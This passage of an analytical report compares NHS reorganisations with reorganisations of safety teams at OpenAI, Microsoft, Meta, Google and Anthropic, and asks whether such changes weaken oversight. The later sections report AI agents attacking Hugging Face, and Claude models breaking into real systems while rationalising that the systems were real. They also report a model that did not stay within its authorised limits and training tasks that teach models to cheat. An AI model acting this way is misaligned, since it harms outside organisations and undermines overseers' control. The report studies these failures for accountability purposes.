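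Poor care could also cause change fatigue. A nurse who knows she is giving poor care may find every new instruction harder to bear, and so report more change fatigue. Asking the same nurses again several months later would help show which came first.

*The Impact of Organisational Changes on Teamwork in Healthcare* (Jabir, Zahari and Daud, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that change sometimes harmed teamwork and sometimes improved it. When three Norwegian hospitals merged their intensive care units, splitting up established teams weakened cooperation. Elsewhere, merging two hospitals left staff confused about their roles. But one redesign of care brought colleagues closer together, and some teams communicated better after the sudden changes of the pandemic. Only four of the 22 studies of planned change mentioned a structured method for managing it, so some of the harm may have come from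 poor planning.

### What is known about injured patients

None of these studies shows that change fatigue injured patients. Zhang and colleagues asked how many patients with hospital-acquired bedsores each nurse had looked after, but used the answer as a measure of the nurse's experience. They did not count how many patients developed bedsores in the nurse's care. The research on English hospital mergers counted deaths but did not measure change fatigue among staff.

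Researchers could test whether change fatigue predicts harm to patients by measuring it on many wards and then tracking what happens to the patients. Deaths, or bedsores found by inspectors from outside the ward, would be more reliable measures of harm than reported incidents. Fatigued staff who have stopped speaking up may report fewer incidents, which could make the most dangerous ward look like the safest.

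### Whether repeated change is worse than one large change

If a hospital merged every two years and each merger had the effect found in Norway, the effects would overlap, because women's sick leave was still higher than normal four years after a merger. If the effects simply combined, between 31% and 32% of women would have a long absence every year, compared with 28.2% in ordinary years and 29.8% in the fourth year after a single merger. But carrying out the same mergers all at once might cause as much sick leave in total, over a shorter period. Repetition does additional harm only if one reorganisation makes people more vulnerable to the next.

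Wynen and colleagues found a disproportionate rise in absence, which suggests this may happen. But the Danish results suggest a large amount of change at once can also do disproportionate harm, since departures hardly rose until employees faced three or more types of change in six months. Neither study compared organisations that made the same changes at different speeds.

A fair test would compare similar hospital units that all had to merge, move and change managers, some within six months and others over several years. Jensen and colleagues collected some of the data needed by having managers report changes for every half-year from 2011 to 2013, but their published analysis used only the last six months.

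## Safety teams at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI reorganises much more often than the NHS. From May 2024 to July 2026 it made at least eight changes to its safety teams or their leaders, counting one that it disputes, or roughly one every three months. But one of these teams had only seven members, and a group that small may settle in weeks, whereas Turner thought an NHS organisation needed two years to settle. The number of changes is therefore weak evidence of harm. Better evidence would be a duty that no longer had anyone responsible for it, a rushed safety review (the testing and sign-off a model must pass before release), or experienced staff who left or stopped speaking up because of the changes.

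Evidence about reorganisation is scarcer for OpenAI than for the NHS. Most of it comes from leaked memos, former employees and short company statements. No inquiry has published minutes, emails and handover notes like those Francis and Kirkup used.

### The teams and how they changed

In December 2023 OpenAI divided safety work partly by how far off the danger was. Safety Systems tried to prevent misuse of existing models, and Superalignment worked on future models more intelligent than people, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A third team, Preparedness, assessed whether the most advanced models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

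Two other teams worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, considered how prepared the world was for it. Accounts of Mission Alignment's work differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's own description of a team that ensured its systems were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The difference matters because closing a team that explained the mission would be a much smaller loss than closing one that made the systems safe.

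The table also draws on The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* and Fortune (2024) for the 2024 closures, and on the newsletter Obsolete for 2025. For the 2026 changes, it relies partly on Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Some of these outlets were relaying reports by WIRED or the Financial Times.

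| Date | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI sets up Preparedness under Madry | Infobae |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who ran Superalignment, leave; OpenAI disbands the team | The Verge |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI moves Madry from Preparedness to work on AI reasoning | Infobae |
| 2024 | Johannes Heidecke succeeds Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems | Stan |
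| September 2024 | Mission Alignment begins under Joshua Achiam | Platformer |
| October 2024 | Brundage leaves and AGI Readiness closes | Fortune |
| April 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela steps down as head of Preparedness; an internal committee takes over all safety governance | Obsolete |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment; Dylan Scandinaro arrives from the rival company Anthropic and leads Preparedness | Platformer, Adnkronos |
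| Early July 2026 | Safety teams join research under Mia Glaese; Heidecke leaves and Saachi Jain becomes interim head of Safety Systems | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | OpenAI divides Preparedness among existing teams, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies disbanding it | Constantin |
| October 2026 | Madry, who left in May, returns to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | Infobae |

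OpenAI's fullest explanation was for the July 2026 merger of safety and research. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, so the demands on safety kept growing. This is a reasonable argument for the merger. If a separate team receives each model only when it is finished, a shorter cycle leaves it less time to find faults. Safety staff who work alongside the researchers can start looking during training.

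The company has said less about the other changes. In 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated governance and that Candela was working in areas he found exciting. Candela described himself as an intern on a health care team. OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that Mission Alignment's members had moved to other roles (Ropek). According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report, OpenAI described splitting up Preparedness as streamlining before its planned initial public offering. Pachocki said he had asked Madry to return and consider how fast AI is progressing and how that should affect the company's strategy.

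OpenAI treats other specialist teams in much the same way as its safety teams. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reported that in November 2026 the company broke up its robotics team and moved the research under Chen, saying that this would speed up progress. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* described a wider reorganisation around the chatbot. OpenAI may therefore have closed its safety teams partly because it dislikes separate teams in general. But closing a safety team carries more risk. OpenAI had already wound down robotics in 2020 and rebuilt it in 2024 with little risk to anyone, whereas if it closed a safety team for four years, it would release many models without that team's work.

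### Who owned each duty

The next table lists the owners that OpenAI or reporters have named for individual duties through the changes. These may not be the people staff actually go to with a problem.

| Duty | Earlier owner | Later owner |
|---|---|---|
| Making future, more capable models safe | Superalignment | Alignment teams, under Glaese by July 2026 |
| Preparing for the arrival of AGI | AGI Readiness | The chief economist for part of the work; Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go |
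| Assessing catastrophic risks | Preparedness, with its own head | Separate leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, who all report to Jain |
| Safety of models already in use | Safety Systems, under Heidecke | Safety Systems, under Jain, who reports to Glaese |
| Safety governance | The Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired in 2025 | Not publicly clear since Agarwal left in July 2026 |

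Most of the duties therefore have a named owner. The dispute over Preparedness is partly about what counts as a team. Constantin complained in the original article that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI told Constantin that it had strong research leaders for each risk, all of whom reported to Jain. Both could be right, since three specialists can report to the same manager without comparing their findings.

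This matters when one risk makes another worse. A model that is good at finding security flaws becomes more dangerous if it can also improve itself, and two specialists might each approve it after assessing only one of these abilities. Jain could prevent this by requiring a joint assessment of each model, which would also avoid repeating the regulator's mistake over the five incidents at Morecambe Bay. But she would have to do this while also running Safety Systems, which was Heidecke's whole job.

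Glaese has even more to do, because she is in charge of alignment, research and safety, and she could become as overloaded as Maidstone's director of infection control. She may also face a conflict of interest. When a safety team wants another month of tests and a research team wants to keep its schedule, both now answer to her. If each team had its own senior manager, those managers would have to argue it out or take the dispute to someone above them. But a single manager can stop a training run without first persuading another department, an advantage the two regulators at Stafford lacked.

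According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Like several NHS reorganisations, the change seems to have repeated an earlier one that did not last.

Madry's return may add another line of responsibility. Sam Altman, the chief executive, welcomed him back to work on the "immense" safety challenges of superintelligence, and this work overlaps with that of Glaese and Jain. In the posts that Infobae quotes, Altman, Pachocki and Madry did not say who would decide if Madry disagreed with Glaese or Jain, though OpenAI may have settled this privately.

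Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that WIRED described a "messy" reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of confusion, but a messy reorganisation doesn't necessarily mean that anybody neglected a duty. No published account identifies a warning that went unanswered because responsibility for it had moved.

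### Whether safety reviews became shorter

The best evidence on why safety reviews fell short points to launch dates rather than reorganisation. Months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations in July 2026, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

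The employees are anonymous, but Frenkel and colleagues had seen messages that set out their concerns. If the account is accurate, people who could have acted received the warning but put the schedule first, so it was not lost between teams. Officials likewise knew that Stafford was short of nurses.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also blamed the pace. He left around the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He therefore averaged at least one launch every three and a half months. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reported that he wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear power plants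 or busy airports, with time for careful planning and several layers of protection against human error.

Complaints about OpenAI's safety procedures predate most of the reorganisations. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* covered a Washington Post report on these complaints in July 2024, two years before OpenAI combined safety with research.

Chen's memo also suggests that the pace of releases helped to cause the reorganisation. If reviews have become worse since July 2026, shorter release cycles could explain both the decline and the new structure. To separate the effects of release pace and reorganisation, an investigator would need each review's start and finish dates, the number of staff who worked on it, and any tests they dropped. Reorganisation would be the more likely cause if reviews got worse just after each change, even when OpenAI had no launch coming up.

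OpenAI kept publishing safety documents after Robinson left. Its *Safety* page lists an update on two GPT-6 models on 7 October and a report on another, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. These dates don't show how thorough the testing was.

### Departures and dismissals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the only available figure for turnover among its safety staff. He told Fortune (2024) that August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left. On his figures, OpenAI lost about 47% of them within months, about twice the share of staff who left the most heavily reorganised Danish hospital units in a full year.

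But this is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety. Young researchers with offers from rival companies also change jobs more readily than hospital staff. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", which sounds like change fatigue, but he attributed it to the company's growing focus on products.

Leike gave a similar reason when he resigned, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that Brundage had run into problems over the research he wanted to publish. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit with much traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* took this remark as an explanation for the departures. Tech Brew summarised the same New Yorker investigation as a case that OpenAI had systematically abandoned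 its founding commitment to safety. All of these accounts are about what the company's leaders wanted. If they are right, OpenAI might have lost almost as many safety staff even if it had not reorganised their teams.

In 2024, departures tended to come before team closures or at the same time. Kokotajlo left before OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, and Leike and Sutskever left in the same week that the closure became public. The company may have closed teams because their leaders had left. In 2026 the reorganisations came first. Achiam became "chief futurist" when OpenAI disbanded his team early in the year, and he resigned in July. Heidecke left after OpenAI merged safety and research. Reorganisation is a more plausible cause of these two exits, although neither man is known to have blamed it.

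The clearest evidence linking reorganisation to morale is second-hand. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. These employees may not have worked on safety, because senior people were leaving from across the company. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists ten others who left in 2026, seven of whom worked in areas such as sales, robotics and marketing. Unnamed sources told Axios that the executive changes were mostly strategic, and one called them an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

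Preparedness has also lost some of its organisational memory through turnover. It has had at least three heads since 2023, one of whom, Scandinaro, led it for about six months. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI and Madry came back, so the company still has access to their knowledge. But Agarwal, who had worked there for at least five years and chaired the committee that oversaw safety decisions, has left.

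Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The dismissals could make the remaining staff less willing to speak up, even though they were not part of a reorganisation. In an open letter, the three warned of a chilling effect already under way among their colleagues. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It also sent staff an internal memo about the case, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

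Korbak had been OpenAI's contact with METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying that OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Wang said that the only reason she was given concerned an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting.

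OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals that it cannot publish. But its other safety staff cannot check those grounds, and some of them will have to decide what they may tell the next outside investigator. If they become more cautious, the dismissals would explain it more simply than change fatigue would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

WIRED reported the merger of safety and research on 10 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work on their own for long periods, attacked Hugging Face. Despite the close timing, the weakness in monitoring was older than the merger, since the two employees had complained about it months before. The reported division of Preparedness came more than two weeks after the attack.

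Earlier reorganisations are not obvious causes either. The most recent was the closure of Mission Alignment, and neither description of that team suggests that it monitored tests. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, were largely responsible for day-to-day security decisions. Brockman had helped to found the company, so he was not a newcomer who had missed a handover.

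In September, according to Kommersant, an OpenAI representative attributed the incidents to a lack of measures for detecting misaligned behaviour and to models that had advanced faster than expected. A short independent investigation that METR published in August covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Neither OpenAI nor METR blamed unclear responsibility or a reorganisation. But METR was studying what the agents did, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI was well managed. OpenAI also has an obvious reason to prefer a technical explanation.

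Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so OpenAI's reorganisations cannot be the whole explanation. The reorganisations could still help explain why OpenAI has had the most known incidents.

Reorganisation might have affected OpenAI's response to the attack more than the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Heidecke was leaving at the time, and Jain was new to his job. An investigator could ask who was responsible for noticing unusual activity that week and whether that person knew they were responsible. OpenAI may also have lost knowledge of the case when it later dismissed two people who had worked on the investigation, although the outside groups METR and Redwood Research had examined its internal records.

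### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI then took several steps that a company with broken oversight probably would not have taken. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Infobae reported that it also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Smith (2026) attributed to safety concerns in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*.

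These decisions were expensive for a company competing with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI made them within three months of merging safety with research, so the merger evidently did not prevent it from stopping work. A spokesperson told reporters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

However, some of these decisions are better evidence than others. The August pause came after the agents had already attacked another company, so oversight worked only after it had first failed. The September pause also followed an incident, but OpenAI found the problem in its own training run. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence, because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and OpenAI acted before the public could use it. OpenAI still released other models in the same series, including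 GPT-6.1 Sol, so it held back one product rather than the whole series.

It is hard to say whether the new structure helped. Executives reportedly dismissed a warning about monitoring before July, but afterwards they paused training more than once. Glaese's wider authority after the merger could explain the change. The attack, which came within days of the merger, could also have changed the executives' minds on its own, because it drew the attention of reporters, politicians and other companies' security staff. Maidstone, for comparison, got its infections under control before it changed its structure.

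The pauses also don't address Robinson's main complaint, which was about relying on the company to notice problems and fix them as they appear. A pause prevents harm only if someone notices the danger in time.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's September pledge, which thezvi understood as a promise of the same access that employees have. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, whether the company would detect a model secretly working against its developers.

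Outside assessors could preserve some organisational memory when OpenAI's own teams change, and could notice when two managers each think the other is watching a training run. But under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Confusion about who is responsible comes to light mainly in such conversations. Kirkup and Francis learned of it by interviewing the people involved, and did not need a regulator's permission to publish what they heard.

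## Reorganisations at Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI has said little about why it made most of the changes to its safety teams. In a recording, a Microsoft executive explained a similar change to the people affected by saying the company wanted to release AI products faster. Meta went further and automated much of the work its human reviewers had done. Google published a safety document late. Anthropic is a useful comparison because its models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' systems, but no similar series of reorganisations there has become public.

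### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles for AI, while a separate ethics and society team helped designers apply them to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team created a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product could hurt people, and later looked for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology.

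In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's two most senior executives in this area were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because more of its work would move into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned that Microsoft was closing the team as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

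One former employee said that product staff did not know how to apply the office's principles, so the team had to show them. After the cut, the remaining members struggled to carry out their plans. Another employee said the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed people to risk. These are complaints about losing practical advice. Nobody described a product that skipped a compulsory review, and nothing they said suggests that the team could have blocked a launch.

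Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people doing this work in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years. It still had three groups working on responsible AI. The company could well have had more people in total but nobody doing what the ethics and society team did. To find out, an investigator could pick a few products released after March 2023 and ask who worked out how the principles applied to each.

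The best-documented dispute is about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned in a memo that the tool could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly, and suggested blocking artists' names from users' requests and creating a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. The launch came five months before the team closed, and the people who made the decision had already received the warning.

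As at OpenAI, the pressure to release products could have weakened safety work at Microsoft even without a reorganisation. An NHS merger can damage oversight by accident while managers are busy with something else, but Microsoft's managers chose to make the central team much smaller. If products became riskier, the main cause may be that choice rather than the disruption of carrying it out.

### How Meta replaced its human reviews

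Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, after laying off some members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of the remaining members moved to the generative AI group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to "core product development", Computing reported. Microsoft had given much the same reason a year earlier. Like OpenAI's later merger of safety with research, the move could help specialists catch problems sooner, but it could also leave them working for managers with deadlines to meet.

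Meta's later changes affected a different group, the people who reviewed new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and children and for the spread of harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), by Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for its products, gave the company's own account of the new system.

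| Stage | Earlier process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Experts often spend hours on research and standard forms | AI fills in key documents, and the product team answers a questionnaire |
| Identifying risks | Human assessors judge the project | In most cases the team gets an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements |
| Approving the launch | The assessors have to agree | The product team confirms that it has met the requirements |
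| Review by a person | Normal for almost every project | For new or complex risks, or when the product team asks for it |
| Checking afterwards | Not described | Meta audits the automated decisions |

Meta disputed part of this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete users' data, and that the system applies them and sends anything they do not cover to a person.

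Whether anyone notices a danger that the rules did not anticipate matters more than whether this counts as a decision by AI, which depends partly on how "decision" is defined. A reviewer talking to engineers might discover such a danger by asking an unexpected question. The automated system depends more on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, and the team may not have thought of the danger either. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

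There are good arguments for automation too. Software can check a feature while engineers are still writing the code, apply the same rule every time and keep up with hundreds of data protection laws. It could also free experts from routine forms so they could concentrate on difficult cases. Meta said at first that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but Allyn and Bond had seen documents in which it considered automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people.

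Protti says that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it carried out 20,000, for example, and automated 90% of them, people would do the other 2,000. If the system wrongly approved changes in 1% of the 18,000 automated reviews, 180 risky changes would go ahead each year. Human reviewers working quickly through 18,000 forms would also miss some, perhaps more than 180. Meta says its outcomes have improved, but Protti gives no error rate for either process.

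In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which relayed a New York Times report. Protti told staff that automated reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". People Matters reported that he called the cuts a "natural next step" and said people would still judge new and complex issues.

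Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Meta also combined three compliance teams into one office run from London. The affected teams appear to have been responsible for meeting the terms of Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was worth $5 billion. Radical Compliance found Protti's explanation plausible, because Meta had hired and fired in bursts and its earlier processes were probably disorganised. Radical Compliance did not know how many people worked in compliance, so it is hard to tell whether losing 100 was a small reduction or a drastic one.

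Automation had been spreading since about April 2025, roughly six months before the cuts. That may have been long enough to find the obvious faults. But the reviewers who had done the job before were among the people best able to notice what the new system missed, and many of them then left.

### Constant change and morale at Meta

In August 2025 Meta was also planning to reorganise its AI teams for the fourth time in six months, according to Reuters' *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025). This overhaul split its Superintelligence Labs into four groups. Alexandr Wang, who ran the labs, told staff in a memo quoted in Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* that "org changes can be disruptive", but he believed that getting the structure right was worth the time. Neither report describes a safety review that stalled because of these changes.

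A much larger reorganisation followed in May 2026. Meta planned to move 7,000 people to new AI projects, and layoffs and transfers together would affect about 20% of its staff, according to Finance.ua's *Meta переводить 7000 співробітників на нові ШІ-напрями та ліквідує менеджерські посади*, relaying Reuters. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March, so the changes would affect about 15,600 people.

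The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported anger and anxiety at Meta, based on interviews with 13 current and former employees. More than 1,000 people had signed a petition against software that tracked their mouse movements to train AI. Staff also posted pictures of elephants to complain that executives had avoided discussing the layoffs for over a month after the news leaked.

This is good evidence of low morale but poor evidence of change fatigue, which involves passivity. People who hand out leaflets and argue with executives in public are still willing to object. Much of their anger was about surveillance and layoffs, so it might have been nearly as strong if the teams hadn't changed. Risk reviewers who had stopped objecting would be a greater safety concern, but the published accounts don't identify any.

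### Google's late safety document

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. In a statement first sent on 2 April, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was coming. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the first card "meager" and "worrisome".

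That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promise, made at an international summit, to report publicly on its models' risks. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

In the statements Nolan quotes, neither Google nor the lawmakers linked the delay to a reorganisation. OpenAI also published a safety document for one of its products weeks late that year, and Nolan noted that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's. Competition to release models is a likelier explanation for similar lapses at three companies than a reorganisation at one. The delay meant that people were using the model before outsiders could check Google's testing, but it doesn't show that Google tested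 too little.

### Breaches at Anthropic

The public evidence does not settle whether Anthropic reorganised its safety teams less often than OpenAI. Anthropic may have kept its teams stable, or its staff may have leaked less to journalists. The comparison between the two companies is therefore much weaker than the one between merged and unmerged primary care trusts, where Gubb knew exactly which trusts had merged.

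On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure their abilities. An outside organisation's test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the breaches to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: they may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

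Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually checked only a sample of test records, after the tests were over. Responsibility could have been unclear, with Anthropic and the outside tester each relying on the other to make sure the environment was sealed. But such a gap can exist between two organisations that have never been reorganised.

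The earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a follow-up letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack in about a week, but only after the victim had made the attack public. These dates are not evidence that Anthropic was better than OpenAI at noticing trouble.

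If Anthropic's safety teams were stable, the breaches show that this kind of failure can happen without repeated reorganisation, though reorganisation could still make it more likely. Both companies were testing very capable models with safeguards reduced, which explains the breaches more directly. Anthropic also says that hacking tests reward persistence and that testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

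Growth also meant that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Models earn rewards for completing these tasks, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat. An automated system flagged suspicious tasks, but the people who made the final decisions could not keep up. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and returned them to training only after someone had fixed them. Even then, reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

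The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described another lapse, in which Anthropic left filters against biological weapons off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters may have stayed off for eleven months because nobody knew whose job it was to check them, but a simple technical mistake could last as long if nobody looked for it.

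### Moving 150 engineers to security work

Anthropic also carried out a large reorganisation, but it moved people towards safety. It temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic dates the start of the effort to early April, more than three months before it discovered the breaches, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as part of the response to them.

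The reassignment changed these people's responsibilities, so it was a reorganisation even though it was temporary. It probably disrupted their ordinary work as much as many of the changes at other companies did. The difference is that Anthropic put the disruption mainly on new products. It also set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. Counting this reorganisation as equivalent to the closure of Microsoft's ethics team would make the count nearly meaningless.

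The effort reduced the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems and tightened limits on outgoing internet traffic, but it overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations, and so still missed the weakness that led to the breaches. Maidstone's regional health authority had made a similar mistake when it concentrated on MRSA. The campaign may have drawn attention away from outside tests, but Anthropic has published nothing to suggest that anyone was watching them closely before April.

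More staff might not have prevented the breaches. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release had not revealed that the models were misaligned to this degree. Even a stable team would have missed the problem if it did not know how to test for it.

### What outsiders cannot see

As with OpenAI, most of the evidence about these four companies comes from leaks and what they choose to publish. The table lists three kinds of record that would help separate the effects of reorganisation from those of fast growth or pressure to release products.

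| Record | What it could show | What is public at these companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dated organisation charts | Who was responsible for a check when it failed, and how often that had changed | Announcements and leaked memos about some teams |
| Review backlogs, with staffing and error rates | Whether reviews slowed down or missed more after a reorganisation | Meta's approximate number of reviews; Anthropic's admission that it fell behind |
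| Staff surveys | Whether reviewers became exhausted or stopped raising concerns | Interviews with small numbers of employees, such as 13 at Meta |

Anthropic acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals depend on people in different departments working together "across reporting lines". An investigator would therefore have to interview those people as well as study the organisation chart.

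Relying on leaks also distorts comparisons between companies. Microsoft's reorganisation is unusually well documented because Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting. A company whose employees never talk to reporters would appear stable even if it moved them often. It could also have worse problems if the employees were quiet because they were afraid.

Politicians can ask for more, as Casar's office did, but a company largely decides what to include in its reply to a letter. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. If the reviewers get access to staff as well as test records, they could find out who was supposed to check the outside environment and whether that person knew.

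Meta's privacy reviews are the best opportunity for a proper test. The FTC settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039. An auditor could take similar projects from before and after the automation in 2025, have experts reassess them, and count how many serious risks each process missed. If the auditor also had monthly figures, a rise in missed risks that began with the automation would point to the new software, while a rise that began after October would point to the loss of the reviewers.

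## Assessing and handing over responsibility before a reorganisation

An audit of the kind Meta faces can find missed risks only after a reorganisation. After the NHS failures, officials and inquiry chairs also proposed that organisations check, before moving or dismissing staff, what work each person does and what they know. Chemical plants and nuclear sites already had rules of this kind.

### The handover rules of 2011 and 2012

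The National Quality Board, which brought together the health department, the regulators and other national bodies, wrote the first rules for the reorganisation that Lansley was planning. Some of the people involved knew about bad handovers. David Nicholson, who asked for the work, had managed the 2006 mergers in the West Midlands. Cynthia Bower, who had run the merged authority there, was in the group that did the work, and the group's chair, Ian Cumming, was now running that authority.

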